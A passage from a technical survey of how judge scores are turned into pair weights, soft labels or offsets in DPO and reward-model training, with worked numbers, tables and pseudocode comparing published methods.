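which again lies between 0 and 1. Correctness consistently gets the largest weight. A solution with sound reasoning and a small arithmetic slip scores around 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one around 0.2, whereas a check of the final answer would simply fail both.

If the judge sets new weights for each solution, the weights alone can create a gap in utility between two solutions. Suppose both solutions get 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for each of the other two components. With weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 the utility is 0.70, and with weights of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8 it is 0.58. Using the same weights for every solution to a problem would prevent this.

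Mohsin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between utility and correctness, which pools two results. On the computational problems, utility correlated at 0.867 with whether the solution was right, and on proofs it correlated at 0.821 with experts' ratings from 1 to 5. These correlations are high for such a small judge. But the extra components are meant to distinguish solutions that are equally correct. The correlation on the computational problems is no evidence that they do, because a score can correlate well with correctness just by separating right solutions from wrong ones.

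Random variation also limits how small a gap the judge can measure. When Mohsin and colleagues had it rescore 200 solutions with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.087. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the judge reverses a true gap of 0.1 about 21% of the time. Averaging five scores for each solution cuts that to about 3%. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the judge repeats every time.

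### What happens when the scale changes

Multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten keeps the responses in the same order but makes every gap between scores ten times as large. In Uni-DPO, the weight is the sigmoid of 0.7 times the gap. Suppose a judge scores a clear pair 8 and 4 and a close pair 6 and 5. The table shows the weights when a developer rescales these scores but keeps the 0.7 unchanged.

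| Scale | Gap, clear pair | Weight | Gap, close pair | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0–10 | 4 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0–100 | 40 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |

On the 0–10 scale, the clear pair counts 41% more than the close one. On the 0–1 scale it counts only 10% more, and on the 0–100 scale the two weights are practically equal. The judge and the pairs are the same, so the difference comes only from the scale. Changing the constant to 7 for the 0–1 scale, or to 0.07 for the 0–100 scale, restores the original weights.

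The normal-curve mapping that Peng and colleagues applied to ArmoRM scores stretches some gaps and shrinks others, so multiplying by a constant can't undo it. If the raw scores are roughly normal, the new gap measures the share of the dataset that falls between the two responses. A raw gap of one standard deviation becomes 3.4 if the lower response is average, but only 0.6 if the lower response is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Two very good answers to an easy prompt can therefore get a small gap even when one is clearly better. The scores also depend on the rest of the dataset, so adding many weak responses would raise the scores of all the others.

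Thresholds have the same problem. Uni-DPO includes an extra loss term that applies only to preferred responses above a certain score. Peng and colleagues set this threshold at 3.2 for text, which they describe as the median score of the preferred responses, and at 8.0 for mathematics. They kept the 0.7 for both, although such different thresholds suggest that the scores were distributed differently. The 3.2 can't be the median for the ArmoRM scores, because about half of all responses score above 5 after the mapping, and the preferred ones should score higher.

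Mohsin and colleagues put their 0-to-1 utilities directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. The largest possible gap between two solutions is then 1, so the formula gives a worthless solution a 27% chance of being preferred to a perfect one.

### What to record

Reproducing the weights requires the judge's exact version, the full prompt and the scale. The raw scores are also worth keeping, as are the mean and standard deviation used in any conversion, since new responses must be converted the same way. The record should also include the number of samples per response, the sampling temperature and the rule for handling ties and verdicts that change with the order of the responses.

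It also matters whether the same judge scores the responses and chooses the preferred one. In the second version of the Uni-DPO data for instruction-tuned models, ArmoRM chose the preferred responses, but the main run used scores from GPT-4o, so some preferred responses may have a lower score than the rejected response in the same pair.

Using the same scores to choose a pair and to weight it tends to overstate the gap in quality. verl-omni's *DPO Training* (2026), the documentation of a training library, describes a recipe that samples up to 16 images per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The winner is chosen partly because its score happened to come out high. The rescoring test by Mohsin and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. If eight equally good solutions each got a score with a standard deviation of 0.087, the best would beat the worst by about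 0.25 on average. The average range they report across the eight solutions to a problem is 0.295, which is not much more. (They also report an average gap of 0.35 between the best solution and the others, which is impossible if the range is right.) Luck can't be the whole explanation, since the solutions their judge ranked first were correct 17 to 19 percentage points more often than the rest on the computational problems. A developer can remove this bias by scoring the chosen pair again and computing the weight from the new scores alone.

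## Turning a score gap into a weight

Once a judge has scored both responses, a weighting function converts the score gap into the pair weight that multiplies the loss. The developer has to decide how much a tie should count, how quickly the weight should grow with the gap, and how to handle negative gaps, where the judge prefers the response that the label rejects. Published methods differ widely on these choices. Depending on the method, a large gap can count 1.4 times as much as a small one, or ten times.

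### The sigmoid in Uni-DPO

Peng and colleagues, who first called their method Omni-DPO, compute the weight from the score gap $g$ as

$$w = \sigma(\eta g), \qquad \eta = 0.7.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how many of the judge's points amount to a clear difference. They also used this value for image data, with scores from yet another judge. (The full loss also has a second weight, which shrinks as the policy learns the pair.)

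If $\eta g$ is a good estimate of the difference in Bradley–Terry rewards, this weight is the probability that the label is right, $1-e$, rather than the $1-2e$ derived earlier, which gives a coin toss no weight. The two are related by

$$\sigma(\eta g) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[2\sigma(\eta g)-1\big],$$

where the bracket is $1-2e$. Every pair therefore gets a fixed half, as in plain DPO, and only the other half depends on the gap.

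### Human grades as multipliers

The scaled Bradley–Terry loss that Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference uses the annotators' grade directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -s\,\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad s \in \{1,2,3\}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and $\Delta$ is the difference between the rewards that the model being trained gives the two responses. In the DPO version, the model margin replaces $\Delta$.

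The loss gives one "much better" label the same weight as three "slightly better" ones. The annotation guidelines give some support for unequal weights. Annotators were supposed to choose "much better" when, for example, one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of taste. They were also supposed to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so some slight preferences may reflect only length. But the guidelines don't imply a ratio of exactly three to one. Rounding the averaged grades also exaggerates small differences. Labels of 1, 1 and 2 give a weight of 1, while labels of 1, 2 and 2 give a weight of 2.

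Wang and colleagues compared this loss with the regular Bradley–Terry loss and with margin Bradley–Terry, which subtracts the grade inside the sigmoid. These are some of their results.

| Reward difference Δ | Grade | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
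| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

They argue that the scaled loss should be more robust to annotation errors because strong preferences, where mistakes are rarer, make up more of its total. The argument is sound as a claim about relative influence. The scaled loss on a "slightly better" pair is the same as the regular loss, so mistakes there have less relative influence only because the other pairs are weighted more heavily.

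Their objection to the margin loss is weaker. They say that a loss of 2.13 on a pair the model already orders correctly could push the model away from the correct prediction. But the gradient for that pair still points towards a larger $\Delta$, and its size is similar under both losses, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. The losses differ much more when the model is badly wrong. When $\Delta$ is −3 and the grade is 3, the margin loss has a gradient of almost 1, its maximum, while the scaled loss has a gradient of 2.86. The larger gradient helps if the label is right but does more damage if it is wrong.

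In their tests on reward models trained from scratch, the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, and the other two losses each scored 91.5. NVIDIA seems to have used scaled Bradley–Terry again for a later 70-billion-parameter reward model, according to *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2025), a listing by the model host Featherless.

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, another reward model, uses much steeper multipliers. INF started from a public set of about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and had GPT-4o grade how much better the chosen answer was, on a three-level scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The multipliers for the three grades are 1, 3 and 10, so a wrong label in the top grade does as much harm as ten in the bottom one. These multipliers are reasonable only if very few top-grade labels are wrong.

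### Powers, thresholds and weights that vanish at a tie

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, raise the gap to a power:

$$w = g^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is plain DPO, and with $\alpha = 1$ the weight is proportional to the gap. For any $\alpha$ above zero, a tie gets no weight, and the weight has no upper limit, so a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate a batch. In tests on Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ produced DPO models with almost identical reward scores.

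They took the gap either from an ordinary reward model or from a "difference model", which reads both responses together and returns a single number for the difference. They used training penalties to push the difference model towards returning zero for identical responses and flipping the number's sign when the order was swapped. The difference model picked the labelled winner in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 67.5% for a reward model with the same training.

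The formula fails when the gap is negative. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it requires the square root of a negative number. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight is negative, and the loss on that pair has no minimum because it keeps falling as the policy moves towards the rejected response. A judge that agrees with 71.5% of human labels gives a negative gap to more than a quarter of the pairs, though the share should be lower on the data the judge was trained on. The simplest remedies are to give these pairs zero weight or to swap their labels and use the absolute value of the gap.

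A hard minimum gap gives full weight to every pair at or above a threshold and none to the rest. Tsai and colleagues used this rule, requiring a gap of at least two points between UltraFeedback responses. For many pairs near the threshold, random variation in the judge's scores determines whether they get full weight or none.

The last function is the earlier weight $1-2e$, which equals $2\sigma(\eta g)-1$ for a gap of $g$ points between the judge's scores. Like the gap, it is zero at a tie and negative when the judge's scores contradict the label.

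The table shows the weights each function gives to four invented gaps. For the human grades, gaps of 1, 2 and 4 stand for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and there is no entry for a gap of 0 because the grades don't include a tie.

| Function | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(0.7g), Uni-DPO | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Human grade, scaled Bradley–Terry | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
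| Steeper grades, INF-ORM | – | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Square root of the gap | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Gap itself | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Minimum gap of 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2σ(0.7g) − 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Only the ratios within a row matter.

### How much the sigmoid filters

The quality weight reduces the influence of ambiguous pairs by at most a factor of two, so it doesn't filter them out as Peng and colleagues suggest. A tie keeps a weight of 0.5, as the first row of the table shows, and no pair can exceed 1. If half of a dataset were ties and the other half had gaps of 4, the ties would still account for 35% of the total weight.

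Changing $\eta$ can't fix this. A larger value moves the weights for all positive gaps towards 1 and leaves ties at 0.5, while a smaller one moves every weight towards 0.5, which is plain DPO with the loss halved. Shifting the function helps. For example, $\sigma(0.7(g-2))$ gives weights of 0.20, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.80 for the four gaps, so a tie gets a quarter of the weight of the clearest pair.

The half weight also matters more as training proceeds. Suppose the policy's margins on the four pairs now equal the score gaps. DPO's gradient factor is then 0.5 for the tie and only 0.02 for the pair with a gap of 4. The tie accounts for 55% of the combined scaling in plain DPO, and multiplying by the Uni-DPO weights lowers its share to 46%.

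The sigmoid gives low weights to pairs where the judge's scores contradict the label. A gap of −2 gives 0.20 and a gap of −4 gives 0.06. But in the mathematics data, the preferred solution always had the higher score, so no weight could fall below 0.5.

Mild damping may still be the right choice. In the earlier example of labellers who guess on half of the close pairs, the sensible weight for a near-tie was also about 0.5. But the sigmoid can't protect the policy from a large group of labels that are pure guesswork.

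### Do weights change what the policy learns?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that their coefficients change how fast the policy learns each pair but leave DPO's optimal solution unchanged. Their proof treats each pair's coefficient as a constant. They say doubtful pairs get small coefficients because a reward model trained for one epoch has not yet fitted them, so a policy trained for the same number of steps has less chance to overfit them.

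The claim about the optimum holds if both possible labels for the same two responses get the same weight. It fails if the weight depends on whether the judge agrees with the label. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers prefer response A to response B, and a judge scores A one point higher. The gap is 1 for the 60 labels that favour A and −1 for the other 40, so Uni-DPO's quality weights are 0.67 and 0.33. In general, if $n_A$ labels favour A and $n_B$ favour B, the weighted loss is lowest at a margin of

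$$m^{*} = \log\frac{n_A}{n_B} + \eta g,$$

where $g$ is A's score minus B's. The first term is the margin that plain DPO would reach, and the second is the judge's opinion. In the example the best margin rises from 0.41 to 1.11, which corresponds to a preference probability of 75% instead of 60%.

Datasets with one label per pair never contain this exact conflict, but they do contain similar pairs with opposing labels. A policy that can't memorise each pair has to compromise between them, and the weights affect that compromise as well as the speed. The judge's scores then influence which response is treated as better, as well as how much each label counts. This may be desirable when the judge is better than the labellers.

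### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make training depend more heavily on fewer pairs. Suppose each pair contributes an update with independent noise of the same variance, and training uses their weighted average. The variance of that average is proportional to $\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. With $n$ equal weights this would be $1/n$, so the weighted data are as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

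equally weighted pairs. This number is the effective sample size. It equals $n$ when all the weights are the same, and it doesn't change if a developer multiplies them all by a constant.

For one pair at each gap in the table, the Uni-DPO sigmoid gives an effective sample size of 3.8 out of 4, so almost none is lost. The effective sample size is 2.6 out of 4 with $2\sigma(0.7g)-1$ and 2 out of 4 with the minimum gap. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 give 2.6 out of 3, while 1, 3 and 10 give 1.8 out of 3.

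The mix of grades also affects the effective sample size. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 43% of the pairs with a non-zero preference are "slightly better" and the rest are stronger. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the effective sample size is between 82% and 91% of the number of pairs, depending on how the stronger pairs are split between the two upper grades. If the training set has the same mix, its 6,766 pairs have an effective sample size of about 5,600 to 6,200. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 can reduce it far more. In an invented dataset with 60% slight, 30% medium and 10% strong preferences, the strong pairs carry 40% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 47% of the number of pairs.

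The loss of effective sample size has to be weighed against the reduction in label errors. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong at a gap of 1, 15% at a gap of 2 and 5% at a gap of 4, and that the three gaps are equally common. With equal weights, wrong labels receive 16.7% of the total weight. The sigmoid lowers this only to 15.2%, while weights of 1, 2 and 3 lower it to 12.5%, and weights of 1, 3 and 10 to 8.9%. On these figures, 1, 2 and 3 seem a better choice than 1, 3 and 10, because they achieve more than half of the reduction and keep 86% of the effective sample size, compared with 59%.

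Removing labels that are pure noise lowers the effective sample size but improves the data, so a low value isn't always a bad sign. The formula also doesn't account for differences in noise between pairs, and it uses the weights at the start of training. Later, DPO's gradient factor changes how much each pair contributes, so the products $w\,\sigma(-m)$ give a more accurate figure.

### Normalising the weights

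Dividing every weight by the training-set average gives the weights a mean of one without changing their ratios. This makes runs comparable. If the three grades are equally common, the average multiplier is 2 for scaled Bradley–Terry and 4.7 for INF-ORM. Under plain gradient descent, an unnormalised run would then take steps two or nearly five times as large as those of an unweighted run, and any difference between the runs might come from the step size alone.

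Adaptive optimizers hide most of this difference, and developers usually train language models with one of them, Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $a$ of recent gradients and another, $b$, of their squares, and takes a step proportional to

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{b}+\epsilon}.$$

If a constant $c$ multiplies every gradient, then $a$ grows by a factor of $c$ and $b$ by a factor of $c^2$. The constant cancels, apart from the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. The relative weights of the pairs still matter, because a heavily weighted pair contributes more to the average than a lightly weighted one. Wang and colleagues used AdamW and tried the same three learning rates for each loss. When training from scratch, the best rate was $3\times10^{-6}$ for the regular loss and $2\times10^{-6}$ for the scaled one, so larger steps probably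 don't explain the scaled loss's advantage.

Gradient clipping breaks the cancellation. Many training scripts cap the gradient's length, often at 1, before passing it to Adam. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 0.4 and 0.8 with normalised weights. Both are under the limit, so the second batch counts twice as much as the first. Without normalisation, an average weight of 4.7 raises the lengths to 1.9 and 3.8. Clipping then cuts both to 1, so the two batches count equally.

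Added loss terms break it as well. Uni-DPO's extra term for high-scoring responses has a coefficient of 0.001 for text and 0.2 for mathematics. Its pseudocode averages the weighted loss over the batch without dividing by the mean weight. If a new judge produced smaller score gaps and the average quality weight fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the added term would count 50% more relative to the preference loss, even with its coefficient unchanged.

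The average should come from the whole training set, not from each batch. If a batch has two pairs, each with a weight of 0.2, dividing by the batch average gives both a weight of 1, which cancels the damping. The distortion is usually small in a batch of 128 pairs, but a graphics card that processes two pairs at a time and normalises each group of two separately will produce this error.

### Pseudocode

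The code below uses the weight that is zero when the two scores are equal. Replacing the second line with `sigmoid(eta * gap)` or the human grade gives the other methods.

```python
# once, before training
gap = score_preferred - score_dispreferred
w = 2 * sigmoid(eta * gap) - 1
w = maximum(w, 0)            # judge contradicts the label: drop the pair
w = w / mean(w)              # mean over the whole training set
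n_eff = sum(w)**2 / sum(w**2)

# at every step, for the pairs in the batch
margin = beta * ((logp_w - ref_logp_w) - (logp_l - ref_logp_l))
loss = mean(-w * logsigmoid(margin))   # divide by the batch size, not sum(w)
```

### Choosing η from the observed gaps

The best way to choose $\eta$ is to check how well the judge's gaps predict human choices. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues grouped their difference model's predictions by the absolute size of the difference and measured how often the model picked the right response in each group. The last two columns below are computed from their figures. The third gives the $\eta$ that makes $\sigma(\eta g)$ equal the observed accuracy when $g$ is at the middle of the range, and the fourth treats the accuracy as the probability $p$ that the label is right.

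| Predicted difference | Accuracy | Implied η | Weight 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 62.6% | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| 1–2 | 71.7% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2–3 | 85.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 3 or more | 97.7% | – | 0.95 |

Accuracy rises steadily with the difference, so the gap is informative. No single $\eta$ fits perfectly, but 0.7 comes close, predicting 59%, 74% and 85% for the first three groups. This value matches Uni-DPO's constant only by coincidence, since the difference model's output is meant to be in log-odds and Uni-DPO's scores are in a judge's points. A developer could also skip the formula and use the last column as the weights.

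For a new dataset, the procedure might run as follows.

1. Plot the gaps and count the ties and negative values. Rescore a sample of responses to find out how much the judge's scores vary by chance, because differences smaller than that variation shouldn't affect the weights much.
2. Choose a few hundred pairs across the whole range of gaps and collect fresh human labels for them. The original labels won't do if the judge learned from them.
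3. Fit $\eta$ by logistic regression without an intercept, using the gap to predict whether people prefer the first response. If people choose the higher-scoring response no more often at large gaps than at small ones, the gaps are no basis for weighting.
4. Compute the weights, the effective sample size and the share of the total weight that near-ties hold. If a handful of pairs dominate, cap the weights or choose a flatter function.

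Without fresh labels, a developer can read some pairs, pick a gap $g_0$ that looks clearly reliable and decide what sigmoid weight $w_0$ it should get. Then

$$\eta = \frac{1}{g_0}\log\frac{w_0}{1-w_0}.$$

A weight of 0.9 at a gap of 3 points gives an $\eta$ of 0.73, close to the Uni-DPO value. This only sets the scale, because it relies on the developer's impression of a clear difference rather than evidence about how often the labels are right.

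## Weighting a pair or changing its target

A pair weight multiplies the loss from outside. The score gap can also go inside the loss, as a soft label or as an offset. A soft label replaces the yes-or-no preference with a target probability $p$, and an offset $\Delta$ is a lead that the policy's margin has to exceed. With $m$ for the model margin, the losses for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -w\log\sigma(m),$$

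$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta).$$

The three losses reduce to plain DPO when $w=1$, $p=1$ and $\Delta=0$, respectively. Conservative DPO is the soft-label loss with the same $p$ for every pair.

### One doubtful pair under each loss

Suppose a pair's label has a 0.7 chance of being right. The weight $w = 1-2e$ is then 0.4, the soft label $p$ is 0.7, and a natural offset $\Delta$ is the log-odds of 0.7, which is 0.85. The gradient factors are $w\,\sigma(-m)$ for the weight, $p-\sigma(m)$ for the soft label and $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ for the offset. These formulas give the values below.

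| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 0.85 | Margin 2 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weight 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Soft label 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Offset 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The weighted loss and the soft-label loss both start with a gradient of 0.2. At a margin of 0.85, the policy's preference probability reaches the soft label's target of 0.7, so the soft-label gradient is zero, while the weighted loss still increases the margin with a gradient of 0.12. At a margin of 2, the soft-label loss reduces the margin with a gradient of 0.18.

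Weighting a pair whose labels all agree changes how fast the policy learns it, but not where the learning stops. A soft label with probability $p$ sets a stopping point at the margin $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy reaches that point when the two log-ratios differ by about 8.5.

Soft labels also work better when the judge's scores conflict with the label. If the score gap gives $p = 0.2$, the policy moves towards the rejected response and stops at a margin of −1.4, whereas a negative weight would keep pushing it in that direction indefinitely.

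### Soft labels from a judge's scores

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set the soft label to $\sigma(\gamma g)$, where $g$ is the score gap and $\gamma$ is a constant. The stopping point is then $\gamma g$, so $\gamma$ matters more here than the corresponding constant does in a weight. In their illustration, a gap of 9 points gets a target of 0.95 and a gap of 3 gets 0.7, which implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.3. With Uni-DPO's constant of 0.7, the targets would be 0.998 and 0.89. Kim, Seo and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on validation accuracy, which is a weak guide because a policy can order every pair correctly and still have margins that are far too large.

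They object to ordinary labels for two reasons. A target of 1 is wrong for a response that is only slightly better, and the policy can reach that target only at an infinite margin, which encourages overfitting. The first objection applies only when each pair has a single label and the policy can memorise it. With many independent labels on the same comparison, the ones and zeros would average out to the right probability.

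Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on two datasets and had GPT-4 grade their answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, from 1 to 10. When trained on UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.40 with DPO and 7.53 with soft labels. The difference was larger when it was trained on a sample of Reddit answers scored by readers' votes, with 6.49 for DPO and 7.23 for soft labels. The model had scored 6.84 before preference training, so DPO made it worse. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so soft labels should help most on data like this.

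*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports the opposite for the ordinary soft-label loss. In one experiment, Google's small PaLM 2-XS learned from about 60,000 pairs to write plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film. The soft labels came from the probabilities that a larger PaLM 2 model gave to "(1)" and "(2)" when choosing the better plan. Against plans by GPT-4, the soft-label policy won 35.7% of comparisons and plain DPO won 66.2%. Yet the soft-label policy was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer.

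The paper's explanation is that fitting preferences and generating good text are different aims. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the training data has one of its two peaks in a low-reward region. Soft labels recover the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action is still poor. This may be the intended effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With exact preferences and a large $\beta$, the policy stays close to the data, and a smaller $\beta$ would move it further. With a soft label of 0.7, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the difference between the log-ratios at the stopping point, from 8.5 to 17.

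The test also favours hard labels. The binary labels for DPO came from rounding the judge's probabilities, and the same judge scored the results, so no label was wrong by the standard used for scoring. The two papers are compatible if soft labels protect the policy against bad labels but limit its improvement when the labels are good.

The paper's alternative replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of the probabilities of both responses. After simplification the loss is

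$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big).$$

A tie, with $p=0.5$, now has no gradient, whereas the ordinary soft-label loss would pull its margin back to zero. This version won 72.4% of comparisons with GPT-4's plans. It worked best with a $\beta$ of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

Geometric averaging is less cautious than it looks, however. It amounts to DPO with a smaller $\beta$ for doubtful pairs, and it keeps increasing their margins without limit. For the pair in the table, its gradient factors are 0.20, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. At a margin of 2, the factor is about the same as for a pair whose label is certain, and at a margin of 4 it is more than three times as large.

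### Matching the judge's gap directly

A developer can also skip the probability and train the margin to equal a rescaled score gap. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct this way and called the method Reward-aware Preference Optimization, according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Most of the preference pairs were synthetic and ranked by NVIDIA's own reward model. NVIDIA ran three rounds of this training to produce the final model, and credited the method with preventing the overfitting it had seen with DPO.

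*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the general form, which minimises a distance between $m$ and $\eta g$, where $\eta$ sets the scale of the judge's rewards. Different distances give different losses with the same target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the preference probabilities $\sigma(\eta g)$ and $\sigma(m)$ gives the soft-label loss plus a constant, and its gradient factor can't exceed 1. With a squared distance, the gradient factor is proportional to the error, so at the start of training it is twelve times as large for a pair with a target of 6 as for one with a target of 0.5. One absurd score from the judge would therefore do much more damage with the squared distance.

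### Offsets

Meta tried an offset when training the reward models for *Llama 2*. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version that subtracted 3 from $m$ for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. Here $m$ is the difference between the reward model's two scores.

An offset raises the margin that the policy must reach, most of all for pairs with large gaps. The gradient factor falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 in plain DPO, and at a margin of $2+\Delta$ with an offset of $\Delta$. If the offset is 0.7 times the gap, that margin is 2.7 for a pair with a gap of 1 and 4.8 for a pair with a gap of 4. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-ratios have to differ by 27 and 48, respectively.

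Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, apply the idea to DPO and interpret it probabilistically. They add noise from the Gumbel distribution, which underlies Bradley–Terry, to the policy's implicit reward for each response. The probability that the preferred response's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than $\Delta$ is then exactly $\sigma(m-\Delta)$.

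The offset in their experiments behaves quite differently from Meta's, because they took the logarithm of the score gap. The logarithm is negative for any gap below 1, and a negative offset makes the pair easier to satisfy. With $\Delta=\log g$ the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m-\log g) = \log\big(1+g\,e^{-m}\big).$$

At a margin of zero the gradient factor is $g/(1+g)$, and at a large margin the loss is close to $g\,e^{-m}$, as in DPO with a pair weight of $g$. So this offset works much like a weight that falls to zero when the two quality scores tie.

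In one test, the policy wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them from 0 to 2. A pair of positive reviews with scores of 1.99 and 1.94 gets an offset of −3.0 and a starting gradient factor of 0.05. A pair with one positive and one negative review, with scores of 1.95 and 0.05, gets an offset of 0.64 and a factor of 0.66. When the offset was instead the raw gap, which is never negative, the policy had to drift about two and a half times as far from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to reach the same reward. This is some evidence that the benefit came from making smaller updates on near-ties.

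Amini and colleagues compared the methods by the reward each achieved for a given amount of drift. On the film reviews, all the best trade-offs came from runs with an offset when there were 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and about two thirds did with 7,500 pairs. The policy was GPT-2 Large, a very old model. On summaries written by a larger model, the offset version beat plain DPO in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, but each temperature was tested on only 100 prompts.

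The only close comparison between offsets and weights here comes from reward models. When Wang and colleagues started training from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, scaled Bradley–Terry scored 93.7 on RewardBench, the offset loss 93.0 and the regular loss 92.7. These results favor weighting, but the differences are small.

### When the labels point both ways

When the same comparison has conflicting labels, Uni-DPO's sigmoid weight does move the stopping point, by the $\eta g$ in the earlier formula for the best margin. That term comes from the balance between the $n_A$ labels for response A and the $n_B$ labels for B. With $m$ as the policy's margin for A over B, the two sides push equally hard when

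$$n_A\,\sigma(\eta g)\,\sigma(-m)=n_B\,\sigma(-\eta g)\,\sigma(m).$$

Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^{z}$, this rearranges to $e^{m}=\frac{n_A}{n_B}\,e^{\eta g}$, and taking logarithms gives the formula. The formula therefore adds the judge's opinion, expressed as log-odds, to the labellers' log-odds.

This can overturn a clear majority. In the invented case below, 70 of 100 labellers prefer B, the judge scores A two points higher, and $\eta$ is 0.7.

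| How the gap enters | Best margin for A | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (plain DPO) | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Equal weight for labels in both directions | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Weight σ(η × gap) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Offset η × gap | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Soft label σ(η × gap) | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Weight 2σ(η × gap) − 1, negative values set to 0 | none | approaches 1 |

An offset gives the same result as the sigmoid weight. With the soft label, the human votes have no effect and the policy learns the judge's preference. The last rule discards all 70 labels for B, so nothing stops the margin from growing.

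Collecting more human labels doesn't reduce the judge's influence. The best margin is still 0.55 with 7,000 votes against 3,000. A developer who wants the judge to act only as a tie-breaker, overridden once there are enough human labels, should give labels in both directions the same weight.

### Weights fade in long training

When the labels don't conflict, a weight's effect fades during training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights influence deep networks early in training, but that the influence shrinks over successive epochs (passes through the data) if the network can fit every training example. Some kinds of regularisation restored part of it. Their experiments didn't include DPO, but its loss has the same logistic form, and a large policy can often fit every pair in a small preference dataset.

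The arithmetic for a single pair shows why. Assume that the pair's margin rises at a rate of $w\,\sigma(-m)$, with time in suitable units. Starting from zero, the margin after time $t$ satisfies

$$m+e^{m}=1+wt.$$

At $t=1$, a pair with a weight of 1 has a margin of 0.44, and a pair with a weight of 0.4 has a margin of 0.19, less than half as large. At $t=100$ the margins are 4.6 and 3.6, so the policy has thoroughly learned the doubtful label too. Both margins keep growing after that, but the difference between them stays close to $\log 2.5$, or 0.92.

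With one epoch, each pair contributes a single update, and a weight of 0.4 gives it 40% of its unweighted push at that margin. There are no later passes to make up the difference, although similar pairs can partly do so. The choice between a weight and a soft label also matters less with one epoch, provided the margins are still small. At a margin of 0.2, a weight of 0.4 gives a push of 0.18 and a soft label of 0.7 gives 0.15. The two diverge on later passes, when the soft label holds the pair at its stopping point.

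### A model of how people assign grades

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise the use of these losses on human strength ratings because none of them includes an account of how people choose a rating. Developers have to pick the offsets, multipliers or probabilities by hand, and pick them again whenever the rating scale changes.

The criticism applies most to the multipliers. A soft label represents the share of people who would prefer the response, and a developer can check it against new labels. The offset has the noisy-lead interpretation, but that interpretation doesn't fully explain grading. If "slightly better" means a lead of more than 1 and "much better" means a lead of more than 3, a lead of 4 counts as both, so the probabilities of the grades don't add up to 1.

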